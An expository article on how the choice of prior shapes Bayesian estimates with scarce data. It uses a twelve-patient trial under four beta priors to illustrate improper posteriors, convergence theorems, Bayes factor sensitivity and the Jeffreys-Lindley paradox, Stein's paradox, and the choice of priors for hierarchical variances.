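# How the choice of prior drives Bayesian estimates when data are scarce, and whether priors can be chosen objectively

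## Prior, likelihood and posterior

Bayesian statistics estimates unknown quantities by using probability to measure uncertainty about them. An analyst starts with a probability distribution over the values a quantity might have, called the prior, then collects data and applies Bayes' theorem to turn the prior into a new distribution, called the posterior. The prior usually has little effect on the result when there are thousands of observations, but it can determine the result when there are only a dozen. Two people with the same data may then reach different conclusions because they started from different priors. Drug regulators face this problem in trials on children and on rare diseases, where patients are few. According to the US Food and Drug Administration's draft guidance *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026), these are among the areas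 where companies most often propose priors that draw on outside information.

A small invented trial shows how the method works. Twelve patients receive a new treatment and three of them recover. The unknown quantity is the recovery rate θ, the share of all such patients who would recover. It is a parameter, an unknown number in a statistical model. The model is a rule that gives the probability of every possible result for every value of the parameter. In this case the model assumes that each patient recovers with the same probability θ, whatever happens to the others. One particular sequence of three recoveries and nine failures then has probability θ³(1 − θ)⁹. There are 220 such sequences, so

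p(3 of 12 | θ) = 220 θ³(1 − θ)⁹.

The likelihood is this expression for the probability of the observed data, treated as a function of θ with the data held fixed. It equals 0.258 at a recovery rate of 25 per cent, 0.085 at 10 per cent, 0.054 at 50 per cent and 0.0004 at 75 per cent. Three recoveries in twelve would be nearly five times as probable if the true rate were 25 per cent as if it were 50 per cent. The likelihood does not give the probability that the rate lies between 20 and 30 per cent, because the area under its curve is 1/13 rather than 1, so it is not a probability distribution for θ. Turning it into one requires a prior.

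The prior, p(θ), supplies what is missing. Bayes' theorem, in the form that Sosa, Martínez and Cruz-Reyes (2025), in *The Bayesian Way*, give for a general parameter θ and data y, is

p(θ | y) = p(y | θ) p(θ) / ∫ p(y | θ) p(θ) dθ.

The numerator multiplies the likelihood by the prior at each value of θ. The denominator adds up those products over all values of θ. This single number only rescales the curve so that the total probability is 1, so the formula is usually shortened to "the posterior is proportional to the prior times the likelihood."

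The simplest prior spreads probability evenly from 0 to 1, so its density is 1 everywhere. The numerator is then just the likelihood and the denominator is 1/13, so the posterior density is 2860 θ³(1 − θ)⁹. Analysts seldom report the whole curve. One common summary is the posterior mean, the average of θ weighted by its posterior probability, which here is 4/14, or 28.6 per cent. Another is a credible interval, a range that contains the unknown quantity with a stated posterior probability. Excluding 2.5 per cent of the probability at each end gives a 95 per cent credible interval from 9 to 54 per cent. Even this flat prior affects the estimate, moving the posterior mean slightly from the observed 25 per cent towards one half.

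### The Beta family and four priors

Most calculations with an unknown proportion use priors from a single family. The Beta(a, b) distribution, with a and b both above zero, has a density proportional to

θ^(a−1) (1 − θ)^(b−1)

for θ between 0 and 1. Its mean is a/(a + b). When a and b are equal it is symmetric around one half, and for a given mean it grows narrower as a and b increase. Setting a = b = 1 makes both exponents zero, which gives the flat prior used above.

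What makes the family convenient is that its formula has the same shape as the likelihood. The factor 220 does not depend on θ and cancels in Bayes' theorem, so it can go. Multiplying what remains gives

θ^(a−1) (1 − θ)^(b−1) × θ³ (1 − θ)⁹ = θ^(a+3−1) (1 − θ)^(b+9−1).

The right-hand side is the Beta formula again, with a + 3 in place of a and b + 9 in place of b. Orloff and Bloom (2014) point out in *Beta Distributions*, their notes for an MIT course, that only one constant can give that curve a total area of 1. The posterior must therefore be Beta(a + 3, b + 9), and there is no need to compute an integral. The update simply adds the 3 recoveries to a and the 9 failures to b.

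Orloff and Bloom then show how to interpret a and b with an example in which a bent coin is tossed in two rounds. The first round gives 8 heads and 4 tails, which turns a flat prior into Beta(9, 5). That posterior is the prior for the second round, and n more heads and m more tails turn it into Beta(9 + n, 5 + m). The second calculation would be the same if the 9 and the 5 had come from someone's judgement rather than from tosses. This is why Real Statistics' *Beta Conjugate Prior* treats a and b as counts of successes and failures. Their sum, a + b, is the prior sample size, the number of observations to which the prior is equivalent.

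The sum of a beta prior's two parameters measures only the prior's weight, expressed as a number of imaginary observations. In the Bayes Rules! textbook chapter *The Beta-Binomial Bayesian Model*, a campaign manager has thirty old polls that put a candidate's support at around 45 per cent. The chapter chooses a Beta(45, 55) prior by trying curves until one matches the centre and spread of those polls. This prior carries as much weight as 100 voters, a number unrelated to how many people the pollsters questioned.

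Four priors will accompany the twelve patients from here on.

The uniform prior, Beta(1, 1), treats every recovery rate as equally plausible before the trial. It also makes the 13 possible results, from no recoveries to twelve, equally probable, which gives the earlier figure of 1/13. Using this prior is like adding two imaginary patients to the data, one who recovered and one who did not.

The Jeffreys prior, Beta(1/2, 1/2), adds half a recovery and half a failure to the observed counts. These fractions cannot represent real earlier patients, but the arithmetic works the same way. The prior's density rises steeply towards both ends, giving a 41 per cent probability to recovery rates below 10 or above 90 per cent, compared with 20 per cent under the uniform prior. This shape comes from a formula that the British geophysicist Harold Jeffreys applied to the statistical model, not from any opinion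 about treatments, so it may look strange as an assumption about a drug.

The favourable prior, Beta(8, 2), represents the opinion of someone who expects about 80 per cent of patients to recover and holds that expectation as firmly as if 8 of 10 earlier patients had done so. It gives a 2 per cent chance that the recovery rate is below one half. The sceptical prior, Beta(2, 18), has the weight of 20 earlier patients of whom 2 recovered. Its mean is 10 per cent, and it gives a 3 per cent chance that the rate exceeds one quarter. Both types have a place in drug trials. The FDA suggests that sceptical priors may suit a drug whose close relatives have failed in several trials, and mentions "enthusiastic" priors as their counterpart.

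Adding 3 and 9 to each pair gives the posteriors Beta(4, 10), Beta(3.5, 9.5), Beta(11, 11) and Beta(5, 27), whose means range from 16 to 50 per cent.

### Priors with infinite total probability

A proportion lies between 0 and 1, so a flat prior for it has a finite area. Many other quantities have no such limits. The usual models allow the change in a patient's weight under treatment, for example, to be any number, positive or negative. An analyst who wants to favour no value might give every point on the number line the same positive density c. The intervals from 0 to 1, from 1 to 2, and so on then each have weight c, and there are infinitely many of them, so the total is infinite however small c is. Such a prior is called improper, because it is not a probability distribution and cannot assign probabilities on its own.

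A flat prior, which gives every value of an unknown θ the same density c, has an infinite total area but can still lead to a valid posterior. Suppose one measurement y equals θ plus a normally distributed error with standard deviation 1. As a function of θ, the likelihood is a bell curve centred on y with a finite area. Multiplying the likelihood by c doesn't affect the posterior, because c cancels from the top and bottom of Bayes' theorem. The posterior is a normal distribution centred on y with standard deviation 1, so a measurement of 4 gives a 95 per cent credible interval from about 2 to 6.

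The same answer emerges as a limit of ordinary priors. For n measurements with average ȳ and a normal prior with mean μ and variance τ², Sosa and colleagues derive the posterior mean

(μ/τ² + nȳ) / (1/τ² + n).

As τ grows, the terms that contain it approach zero and only ȳ remains. The constant prior is the limit of a normal prior as its width increases without bound.

The posterior is proper if the area under prior times likelihood is finite, and the analyst can then use it like any other. If the area is infinite, no rescaling can bring it to 1, so the posterior is improper.

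The twelve patients can illustrate both outcomes. The log-odds of recovery, log(θ/(1 − θ)), takes every value on the number line as θ goes from 0 to 1, so a constant prior on that scale is improper, as *Tutorial for Bayesian forensic likelihood ratio* (2013) notes. In terms of θ, this is the Haldane prior, with density proportional to 1/(θ(1 − θ)). It is in effect Beta(0, 0), which adds no imaginary patients to the data. After three recoveries and nine failures, the posterior is Beta(3, 9), which is proper and has a mean of exactly 25 per cent.

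If none of the twelve had recovered, the product of prior and likelihood would be (1 − θ)¹¹/θ, which grows without limit as θ approaches zero. The area under this curve is about 2.2 between 0.1 and 1 per cent and about 2.3 between 0.01 and 0.1 per cent. Each further tenfold step down adds another 2.3, so the total area is infinite. The same happens near θ = 1 if all twelve recover. It also happens in any trial with a single patient, because the result must be none or all. The Haldane prior therefore fails most often in very small samples, where such results are common.

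Such a posterior does not give ordinary probabilities. If the area under the curve near zero is infinite, one cannot calculate the probability that the rate is below 5 per cent. Taraldsen, Tufto and Lindqvist (2018), in *Statistics with improper posteriors*, develop a theory in which an improper posterior still gives conditional probabilities. For example, given that the rate lies between 1 and 10 per cent, one can calculate the probability that it is below 5 per cent. This reading of the curve is coherent, and they argue that it correctly represents what can be learned from zero recoveries. But it helps only someone who can justify the restricted range on other grounds, and they acknowledge that even statisticians who accept improper priors reject this form of inference.

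An improper posterior is easy to spot in a model with one parameter. It is harder to spot in larger models, because analysts usually explore their posteriors with Markov chain Monte Carlo, which draws a long chain of random values without computing the total area. Tak, Ghosh and Ellis (2017), in *How proper are Bayesian models in the astronomical literature?*, reran a classic example with two measurements, −10 and 10, of quantities that vary around a common mean with unknown variance σ². They used a prior proportional to 1/σ², which makes the posterior improper whatever the data. The program still produced 10,000 draws with a single-peaked histogram and diagnostics that showed no problem. Only a chain that started with σ² close to zero would have revealed the problem, by getting stuck there. In a simpler model, where the measurements vary directly around one mean, the same prior gives a proper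 posterior with two or more observations, so one cannot tell from the prior alone whether the posterior will be proper.

Tak and colleagues also went through 75 articles from two astronomy journals in 2017 and found 23 that used Bayesian methods without establishing that the posterior existed. Twenty of these had left their priors unclear, often by giving no range for a flat one, so the count measures missing checks more than wrong results. Collecting more data does not always ensure that the posterior exists. *Problematic Posteriors*, part of the documentation for the widely used statistics program Stan, describes a model in which two parameters enter only through their sum. The data can determine the sum but not the individual values, and constant priors on both parameters leave an unlimited range of pairs that fit equally well. Proper priors remove the risk that the posterior does not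 exist, and all four priors for the twelve patients are proper.

### From constant priors to competing schools

Bayesian inference has used flat priors from the start. Fienberg (2006), in *When Did Bayesian Inference Become “Bayesian”?*, traces them to an essay by Thomas Bayes, published posthumously in 1763, which put a uniform prior on an unknown proportion, and to Pierre Simon Laplace, who did the same in 1774 and argued for it more explicitly. "Inverse probability", as people came to call the approach, dominated statistical practice through the nineteenth century. Critics such as George Boole and John Venn attacked its constant priors, but it remained dominant largely because nobody had a workable replacement. Ronald Fisher, Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson provided one in the 1920s and 1930s with frequentist methods, which use no prior and judge a procedure by how it performs over many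 repeated data sets. Berger (2004), in *The Case for Objective Bayesian Analysis*, sees these methods as a response to the reliance on constant priors. Jeffreys meanwhile revived the search for formal rules for choosing priors, above all in his *Theory of Probability* of 1939. In Italy, Bruno de Finetti was developing the opposite view, that a probability is a personal degree of belief. L. J. Savage built on this view in the United States in the 1950s, and the subjective school then grew quickly. Berger counts Bayes and Laplace as the first objective Bayesians. Fienberg's *Does it Make Sense to be an “Objective Bayesian”?* (2006) objects that neither man chose his prior to meet the demands of objective science, and that Laplace himself defined probability as degree of belief.

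Statisticians still disagree about whether priors can be chosen objectively. Berger recommends formal rules for much everyday work, while Fienberg compares the search for an objective prior to the quest for the Holy Grail. The FDA says of priors meant to carry no outside information that "no single approach is universally preferred to others". The disagreement matters most when the choice of prior changes the estimate a lot, and the size of that change can be calculated for twelve patients, fifty or a thousand.

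## How many observations it takes to outweigh a prior

With s recoveries among n patients, the posterior mean under a Beta(a, b) prior is (a + s)/(a + b + n). Splitting this fraction in two shows what the prior contributes:

Suppose a success rate has a Beta(a, b) prior, and n independent trials produce s successes. The posterior mean is then a weighted average of the prior mean, a/(a + b), and the observed proportion, s/n: (a + s)/(a + b + n) = [(a + b)/(a + b + n)] × [a/(a + b)] + [n/(a + b + n)] × [s/n]. The data therefore have more weight than the prior when n is greater than a + b.

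The posterior mean is a weighted average of the prior mean, a/(a + b), and the observed rate, s/n. The weight on the prior is the prior sample size, a + b, divided by a + b + n. With twelve patients, that weight is 8 per cent for the Jeffreys prior, 14 per cent for the uniform, 45 per cent for the favourable and 63 per cent for the sceptical. The table gives the posterior means for three trials in which exactly a quarter of the patients recover.

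| Prior | Prior sample size | 3 of 12 | 12 of 48 | 300 of 1,200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, Beta(1, 1) | 2 | 28.6% | 26.0% | 25.0% |
| Jeffreys, Beta(1/2, 1/2) | 1 | 26.9% | 25.5% | 25.0% |
| Favourable, Beta(8, 2) | 10 | 50.0% | 34.5% | 25.5% |
| Sceptical, Beta(2, 18) | 20 | 15.6% | 20.6% | 24.8% |

After twelve patients, the person with the favourable prior expects half of future patients to recover, and the sceptic expects fewer than one in six. After 1,200 patients, their estimates differ by less than one percentage point.

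In one sense the data outweigh a prior as soon as n exceeds a + b, which takes 11 patients for the favourable prior and 21 for the sceptical one. The twelve patients meet this test for the favourable prior, yet the estimate is still double the observed rate. A stricter test requires the posterior mean to be within one percentage point of the observed 25 per cent, which takes 540 patients for the favourable prior and 280 for the sceptical one. The favourable prior has half the prior sample size but needs nearly twice as many patients because its mean is 55 points from the observed rate, compared with 15 for the sceptical prior.

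A prior's effect on the estimate therefore depends on how far its mean is from the data as well as on its sample size. Jones, Trangucci and Chen (2020) note in *Quantifying Observed Prior Impact* that a prior mean far enough from the data can shift the estimate by any amount, so the prior's effect cannot equal that of a fixed number of observations. They propose measuring the effect for the data actually observed.

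The prior's influence also shrinks faster than the uncertainty does. Ghaderinezhad and Ley (2018), in *A general measure of the impact of priors in Bayesian statistics*, compare whole posteriors using the Wasserstein distance, the average distance you would have to move the probability in one distribution to turn it into the other. Their formula for a proportion compares any beta prior with the Haldane prior, which adds nothing to the data. For the favourable prior, it gives a distance between 0.25 and 0.42 after 3 recoveries in 12 patients, and between 0.0045 and 0.0054 after 300 in 1,200. In all their examples, the distance shrinks in proportion to 1/n. The width of the posterior shrinks only in proportion to 1/√n, so once the sample is much larger than the prior sample size, quadrupling the sample halves the uncertainty but cuts the prior's effect to about a quarter. The favourable prior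 moves the mean by 2.4 posterior standard deviations with 12 patients and by 0.4 with 1,200.

### The same rule for an average

The posterior mean for normal measurements, given earlier for a standard deviation of 1, is a weighted average too. Let the measurements vary around an unknown mean μ with any known standard deviation σ, and let the normal prior for μ have mean μ₀ and standard deviation τ. Jones and colleagues write the prior variance τ² as σ²/r, which gives the posterior mean

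[r/(n + r)] × μ₀ + [n/(n + r)] × ȳ,

where ȳ is the average of the n measurements. The prior sample size is r = σ²/τ², and it need not be a whole number.

Suppose patients' weight changes under a treatment vary with a standard deviation, σ, of 6 kg, and an analyst's prior for the average change has a standard deviation of 2 kg. The prior's sample size, r, is then 9, and with twelve patients the prior has 43 per cent of the weight in the estimate. If the scales were less accurate or the patients more varied, so that σ was 12 kg, the same prior would have a sample size of 36. It would then have 75 per cent of the weight with twelve patients, because each measurement would carry less information.

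### Large samples that hold little information

Data are scarce when they contain little information about the quantity being estimated, and even a long list of observations can contain little. An example is an event that never happens. Suppose a new valve works in all ten of its tests. For the failure rate, the uniform prior gives a posterior mean of 1/12, or 8.3 per cent, and the Jeffreys prior gives 0.5/11, or 4.5 per cent. If the valve works in 1,000 tests out of 1,000, the estimates fall to 1/1,002 and 0.5/1,001, but the first is still about twice the second. The gap between the estimates shrinks like 1/n, but so do the estimates themselves, so their ratio approaches two. For a part whose failure kills someone, a factor of two in the expected number of failures is a large disagreement, and it comes entirely from the choice between two priors that analysts use when they have no opinion.

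The choice of prior also affects the upper limit. Engineers and doctors often use the "rule of three", which takes 3/n as an approximate 95 per cent upper limit after no events in n trials. Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen (2009), in *The Rule of Three, its Variants and Extensions*, found that among the common noninformative priors only the uniform and one due to Arnold Zellner agree with this rule. The Jeffreys prior gives a limit of about 1.9/n. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* concludes that real outside knowledge is most valuable in such problems, since the noninformative priors can give conflicting results. It also warns against choosing a high limit just to be safe, advising that "it is better to be candid than conservative". Using 3/n as the estimate in a cost calculation triples the expected number of failures compared with using the uniform prior's posterior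 mean.

A prior with the right mean can still give poor results when events are rare. *Improved control of Dirichlet location and scale near the boundary* examines beta priors for events whose probability is around 1/n or smaller. In that 2024 paper, a prior centred on exactly the true rate, one in a thousand, produced 95 per cent credible intervals that contained the true value in only about 10 per cent of repeated data sets. When a distribution is very lopsided, most of its probability can lie far from its mean. Beta(0.001, 0.999), for example, has a mean of one in a thousand, but it puts 98.6 per cent of its probability on rates below one in a million. Its prior sample size is 1, so it carries the weight of a single imaginary observation. Yet after 1,000 trials with no event, it gives a posterior mean of one in a million, about a thousandth of what the uniform prior gives.

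In *Choosing informative priors in Bayesian regression models*, Lüdecke, Makowski and colleagues (2026) analysed falls among 526 patients in two Hamburg hospitals. They estimated the odds ratio for severe dementia, which is the odds of a fall for these patients divided by the odds for patients with mild or no dementia. Few patients had both severe dementia and a fall, and those few determine the estimate. A conventional regression gave an odds ratio of 8.87, with an interval from 1.66 to 165. With a prior centred on 3.5, based on earlier research, the estimate fell to 4.01 and the interval narrowed to between 1.99 and 8.78. The second result is more believable, but much of its precision comes from the earlier research, and the estimate has moved most of the way to the prior's centre.

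Data can also be scarce because a model has many unknown parameters. Smid and Winter (2020), in *Dangers of the Defaults*, suggest looking at the number of observations per parameter, and regard a ratio of about two as very small. Their example is a questionnaire with fifteen items that measure three underlying traits. The model has 48 unknown parameters: 12 for how strongly items reflect their trait, 15 for the items' average levels, 15 for their leftover variation, and 6 for how the traits vary and move together. With 100 respondents, there are only 2.08 observations per parameter. The ratio is a rough guide, because some parameters are harder to estimate than others. Kass and Wasserman (1996), in *The Selection of Prior Distributions by Formal Rules*, review dozens of rules for choosing priors and conclude that it is dangerous to trust any default when the sample is small relative to the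 number of parameters. Flat priors on many parameters at once can be especially misleading.

### What the long run guarantees

The Bernstein–von Mises theorem states how the prior drops out as data accumulate. Let θ₀ be the true value and θ̂ the maximum likelihood estimate, the value that makes the observed data most probable. Let I(θ₀) be the Fisher information, which measures how sharply a single observation distinguishes θ₀ from nearby values. As n grows, the posterior approaches a normal distribution with

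mean θ̂ and variance 1/(n I(θ₀)).

"Approaches" is used in a strong sense, meaning that the largest difference between the probabilities the two distributions give to any set of values tends to zero. The limit does not depend on the prior. For a proportion, θ̂ is the observed rate and I(θ₀) is 1/(θ₀(1 − θ₀)). After 300 recoveries in 1,200, using the observed rate for θ₀, the normal curve has 95 per cent of its probability between about 22.5 and 27.5 per cent. The favourable prior's credible interval runs from about 23 to 28 per cent and the sceptic's from about 22 to 27. With 3 recoveries in 12, the normal curve approximates the posterior poorly. Its 95 per cent range starts at half a per cent, while the credible interval under the uniform prior starts at 9 per cent.

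The standard version of the theorem assumes that the model is correct and smooth, and that the true value is not at the edge of its possible range. It also requires three conditions that often fail in ordinary applications.

For data to outweigh the prior, the number of parameters must stay fixed as the data grow. If every new hospital in a study adds two patients and has its own recovery rate, the estimate of each rate will still depend on only two patients and a prior, however many hospitals the study includes.

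For the data to outweigh the prior, the parameters must be identifiable, meaning that different values imply different probabilities for the data. The two parameters in the Stan example are not identifiable, because only their sum affects the data. If they have independent normal priors with equal variances, the posterior for their difference is identical to the prior no matter how many observations are collected.

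Finally, the prior must not rule out the true value. An analyst who is sure that a treatment helps at least half of patients might spread the prior evenly between 50 and 100 per cent. If the true rate is 25 per cent, more data will only concentrate the posterior just above 50 per cent. The theorem requires the prior density to be continuous and positive around the true value. All four priors for the twelve patients meet this condition for any true rate strictly between 0 and 1.

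Related results show when people with different priors will come to agree as data accumulate. Savage proved an early one in 1954, for a finite list of hypotheses and repeated independent observations. If the recovery rate is either 25 per cent or 50 per cent, then by Bayes' theorem three recoveries in twelve patients multiply anyone's odds in favour of 25 per cent by 4.8. Someone who starts at 1,000 to 1 against 25 per cent will, if a quarter of patients keep recovering, reach even odds after about 53 patients and more than 2 to 1 in favour after 60. Each further factor of ten in the starting odds requires about 18 more patients. Many more are needed when the hypotheses are closer together, and separating 25 per cent from 30 takes about 370 patients for each factor of ten. No amount of data can change a prior probability of exactly zero, because zero multiplied by anything is still zero.

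David Blackwell and Lester Dubins extended this in 1962 to predictions about the whole future course of the data. *Persistent Disagreement and Polarization in a Bayesian Setting*, by Nielsen and Stewart, gives a version in which two people share a growing body of evidence that eventually settles every question at issue. If the first person gives probability zero to every event that the second does, then the first is certain (with probability 1) that the largest gap between their probabilities for any event will shrink to zero. This condition on zero probabilities is called absolute continuity, and *Merging and testing opinions* (Pomatto, Al-Najjar and Sandroni, 2014) shows that it is essentially necessary as well as sufficient.

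These guarantees are weaker than they may sound. Nielsen and Stewart object that absolute continuity assumes a great deal of initial agreement, which no principle of rationality requires. They also stress that the certainty is the person's own, and it comes from the same prior whose influence is in question. The proof also relies on countable additivity, the rule that the probabilities of infinitely many separate events add up to the probability that one of them occurs. Savage's own axioms for personal probability do not include this rule, and Pomatto and colleagues construct opinions that satisfy those axioms and start out compatible but still disagree forever.

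Even when all their conditions hold, the theorems don't specify how many observations agreement will take. A Beta(800, 200) prior meets all the requirements of Bernstein–von Mises. Yet after 3 recoveries in 12 patients its posterior mean is 79 per cent, and it would take 54,000 patients, a quarter of them recovering, to bring that mean within a point of the observed rate. With any small data set, one can get almost any estimate by choosing a suitable well-behaved prior, and every such prior converges eventually. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* credits Rudolf Carnap, in 1945, with the objection that a rule about the long run doesn't constrain what anyone should believe in the short run. One reply it records is that convergence is only a minimum qualification for a prior, to be combined with other requirements. That seems right, but the choice among the four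 priors for the twelve patients then depends on those other requirements.

In the short run, shared evidence can make people disagree more. Nielsen and Stewart give a case with one toss of a coin that both people consider fair. They disagree about some unrelated claim, which one thinks 10 per cent probable and the other 90. Before the toss, both give a probability of one half to the statement "either the claim is true and the coin lands heads, or the claim is false and the coin lands tails". If the coin lands heads, the statement is true exactly when the claim is, so one person's probability for the statement drops to 10 per cent and the other's rises to 90. The trial of twelve is a very mild case of the same effect, since the uniform and Jeffreys priors both have a mean of 50 per cent but their posterior means differ by 1.6 points.

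### Testing whether an effect is exactly zero

In estimation, enough data will usually make a reasonable prior irrelevant. Tests of a point hypothesis, such as "the treatment has exactly no effect on weight", work differently. A continuous prior gives any single value a probability of zero, so the analyst has to assign some probability to an effect of exactly zero and spread the rest over other values. The usual measure of the evidence is the Bayes factor, the probability of the data under one hypothesis divided by their probability under the other. Multiplying the prior odds by the Bayes factor gives the posterior odds.

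Take the weight trial again, with n patients and a known standard deviation σ. Under the point hypothesis the average change μ is 0. Under the alternative, μ has a normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation τ. Let z = √n ȳ/σ, the observed average measured in standard errors. *On the Mathematics of the Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox* (2015) derives the Bayes factor for a single observation with variance 1. For n observations it becomes

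B = √(1 + nτ²/σ²) × exp[−(z²/2) × nτ²/(σ² + nτ²)],

where values above 1 favour the point hypothesis.

Suppose 100 patients, with σ at 6 kg, gain 1.18 kg on average. Then z is 1.96, which is just significant in a conventional test. If the treatment did nothing, an average at least this far from zero would occur 5 per cent of the time. With τ equal to 6 kg, the square root is about 10.05 and the exponential 0.149, so B is 1.5, which slightly favours no effect. With τ equal to 60 kg, the square root is about 100 and the exponential barely changes, so B is 14.7. Starting from even odds, the probability of no effect is 60 per cent under the narrower prior and 94 per cent under the wider one. Without the lump at zero, the choice of τ barely affects the estimated average change. The posterior mean is 1.16 kg under the narrower prior and 1.18 kg under the wider one.

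The Bayes factor is so sensitive to the prior because the probability of the data under the alternative is an average over that prior. A standard deviation of 60 kg puts nearly all of the prior probability on enormous gains and losses that did not occur, so the actual result has a low probability under the alternative. A narrow prior can reverse the conclusion. With τ at 1.2 kg, B is 0.48, or about 2 to 1 in favour of an effect. That is close to the maximum, since at z = 1.96 no normal prior centred on zero yields more than 2.1 to 1 against the point hypothesis.

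The Bayes factor depends on τ however large the sample. Once nτ² is much larger than σ², the Bayes factor in favour of the point hypothesis is roughly (τ√n/σ) × exp(−z²/2), so a prior ten times as wide multiplies it by ten at every sample size. The formula also gives the Jeffreys–Lindley paradox, which Dennis Lindley published in 1957 and Jeffreys had already noticed. If z stays at 1.96 while n grows, the conventional test still rejects the point hypothesis at the 5 per cent level, while the Bayes factor in favour of that hypothesis rises without limit. With τ at 6 kg, it is 1.5 for 100 patients, 14.7 for 10,000 and 147 for a million. According to *The Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox and Discovery Criteria in High Energy Physics* (2013), Lindley's original version needed a crucial correction from M. S. Bartlett, who published it the same year and drew attention to the prior's width.

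The paradox holds z fixed as the sample grows, but in real studies z would usually change. If the average gain remained 1.18 kg with 1,000 patients, z would be 6.2, and the odds in favor of an effect would be about 7 million to 1 under the narrower prior and 700,000 to 1 under the wider. The odds would still differ by a factor of ten, but that wouldn't change anyone's conclusion. The width of the prior determines the conclusion when the evidence is borderline, which can happen at any sample size.

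Statisticians have proposed several ways to avoid the paradox. *50 shades of Bayesian testing of hypotheses* (2022) notes that one can replace the point with an interval, such as "the average change is less than half a kilogram", and use a single prior throughout. This works when the interval is wide enough, but spreading the lump of probability over a very narrow interval around zero leaves the paradox essentially intact, as the physics paper points out. *Objective Bayesian approach to the Jeffreys-Lindley paradox* (2020) removes the dependence on n with a prior constructed to be indifferent to the sample size. Kass and Wasserman recount that Jeffreys kept testing apart from estimation and chose different priors for the two. They suggest a prior with as much information as one observation, which in the weight trial means setting τ equal to σ. Bartoš, Marsman and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient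 Bayes Factor Sensitivity Analysis via Posterior Density Ratios*, consider the sensitivity natural because the prior is part of the hypothesis in a test, so changing it changes the question and should change the answer. On that view, an analyst has to be able to defend τ as a statement about plausible effects, which would be hard to do for 60 kg.

An improper constant prior has an arbitrary height c. This height cancels in estimation, but in a test of a point hypothesis it appears only in the marginal likelihood under the alternative, so the analyst can make the Bayes factor any positive number by choosing c.

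## Why very wide priors can distort small-sample estimates

Many analysts make the prior very wide to try to remove its influence. This usually works when estimating a single average, because the likelihood is a bell curve that rules out the extreme values the prior allows. It can fail when a model has many wide priors at once, or when the likelihood does not rule out extreme values. In a test of a point hypothesis it backfires, because widening the prior raises the Bayes factor in favour of that hypothesis.

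An example due to the statistician Bradley Efron shows what many flat priors can do together. Take 100 unknown means, μ₁ to μ₁₀₀, measure each one once with a normal error of standard deviation 1, and give each a flat prior. As with a single measurement, the posterior for each mean is then normal, centred on its measurement xᵢ with standard deviation 1. Now let the quantity of interest be the sum of the squared means, S = μ₁² + … + μ₁₀₀². The average of a squared quantity equals its squared average plus its variance, so the posterior mean of μᵢ² is xᵢ² + 1, and

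posterior mean of S = Σxᵢ² + 100.

If all the true means are zero, S is zero. Each measurement is pure noise with an average square of 1, so Σxᵢ² is about 100 and the posterior mean of S is about 200. The posterior standard deviation is about 24, so the 95 per cent credible interval runs from roughly 150 to 250. The calculation counts the noise twice, once in the scatter of the measurements and again in the uncertainty about each mean. An unbiased estimate would subtract 100 from Σxᵢ² instead of adding it.

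Charles Stein proved in 1959 that the problem gets worse as the number of means grows. With p means, the posterior mean of S is too high by about 2p, while the width of the credible interval grows only like √p as long as the true means stay within fixed limits. The interval's coverage, the share of repeated data sets in which it contains the true value, therefore falls towards zero, even though its posterior probability is always 95 per cent. *Covariant priors and model uncertainty* (2015) discusses Stein's result as one of the paradoxes that arise with priors derived from a statistical model, and looks for a solution in uncertainty about the model itself.

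Together, the 100 flat priors strongly favor large values of S. In 100 dimensions, the region where S is below 200 has 2⁵⁰ times the volume of the region where it is below 100, so the flat prior gives values of S between 100 and 200 about 10¹⁵ times the weight of all values below 100. Few people who choose flat priors for the means would accept that weighting. Making the priors proper doesn't help, since normal priors with a standard deviation of 1,000 lead to practically the same posterior. Kass and Wasserman argue more generally that impropriety is not the main source of such trouble. When an improper prior gives bad results, they take it as a sign that the problem is hard and expect very wide proper priors to give bad results too.

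A flat prior can mislead even with one parameter. *What's wrong with Bayes* (2019) considers an estimate one standard error above zero, a result that noise often produces. With a flat prior, the posterior probability that the true effect is positive is 84 per cent, or odds of about 5 to 1. If effects in the field are usually about half a standard error in size, a normal prior with that standard deviation gives 67 per cent, or 2 to 1. The flat prior gives a higher probability because it treats huge effects as being as plausible as small ones.

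Berger's lecture at OBayes 2025, a conference on objective Bayesian methods, covers the classic result that combining measurements can improve the estimates of several means. With a flat prior, the estimate of each mean is its own measurement. For one or two means, no other method has a smaller expected total squared error for every set of true values. For three or more, Willard James and Stein found a method that does. It multiplies every measurement by 1 − (p − 2)/Σxᵢ², where p is the number of means and the xᵢ are the measurements. This usually pulls all the estimates towards zero. When 100 true means are all zero, the method's total squared error averages 2, compared with 100 for the raw measurements.

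A Bayesian can get a similar effect by treating the 100 means as draws from a normal distribution centred on zero with an unknown standard deviation τ. If Σxᵢ² is exactly 100, a flat prior on τ gives a posterior mean for S of about 8 instead of 200. The estimate now depends on what the data and the prior imply about τ, which is easy to estimate from 100 means but hard to estimate from three.

### How much a few groups differ

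Researchers use these models, called hierarchical models, when data come in groups such as schools, hospitals or families. Let τ be the standard deviation of the true group effects. If a group's own estimate has standard error s, its weight in the final estimate is τ²/(τ² + s²), and the average of all groups gets the remaining weight. Suppose one school's pupils gain 28 points from a coaching programme, with a standard error of 15, and the average over all schools is 8 points. The school's final estimate is 10 points if τ is 5 and 21 points if τ is 20. The prior on τ therefore affects every group's estimate.

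The likelihood for τ does little to rule out very small or very large values. Observed differences between groups could always be pure noise, so the likelihood stays above zero as τ approaches zero. For large τ, it falls roughly in proportion to 1/τ^(J−1), where J is the number of groups, so it falls slowly when there are few groups.

For years a common default was the inverse-gamma(ε, ε) prior, which gives the variance τ² a density proportional to

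(τ²)^(−ε−1) exp(−ε/τ²).

This prior is mathematically convenient, and the examples for BUGS, a widely used program for Bayesian computation, set ε to 0.001. With ε that small, the prior gives almost equal weight to every tenfold range of τ above about 0.03, such as 0.1 to 1 and 10 to 100. Below about 0.03, the density drops sharply.

Suppose there are eight groups, each estimate has a standard error of 10, and the estimates vary exactly as much as noise alone would make them. A uniform prior on τ gives a posterior probability of 9 per cent that τ is below 1. For the same data, the inverse-gamma prior with ε at 0.001 gives 58 per cent. Reducing ε to one millionth raises the probability to 74 per cent, even though it might seem to make the prior less informative. As ε approaches zero, the probability approaches 100 per cent.

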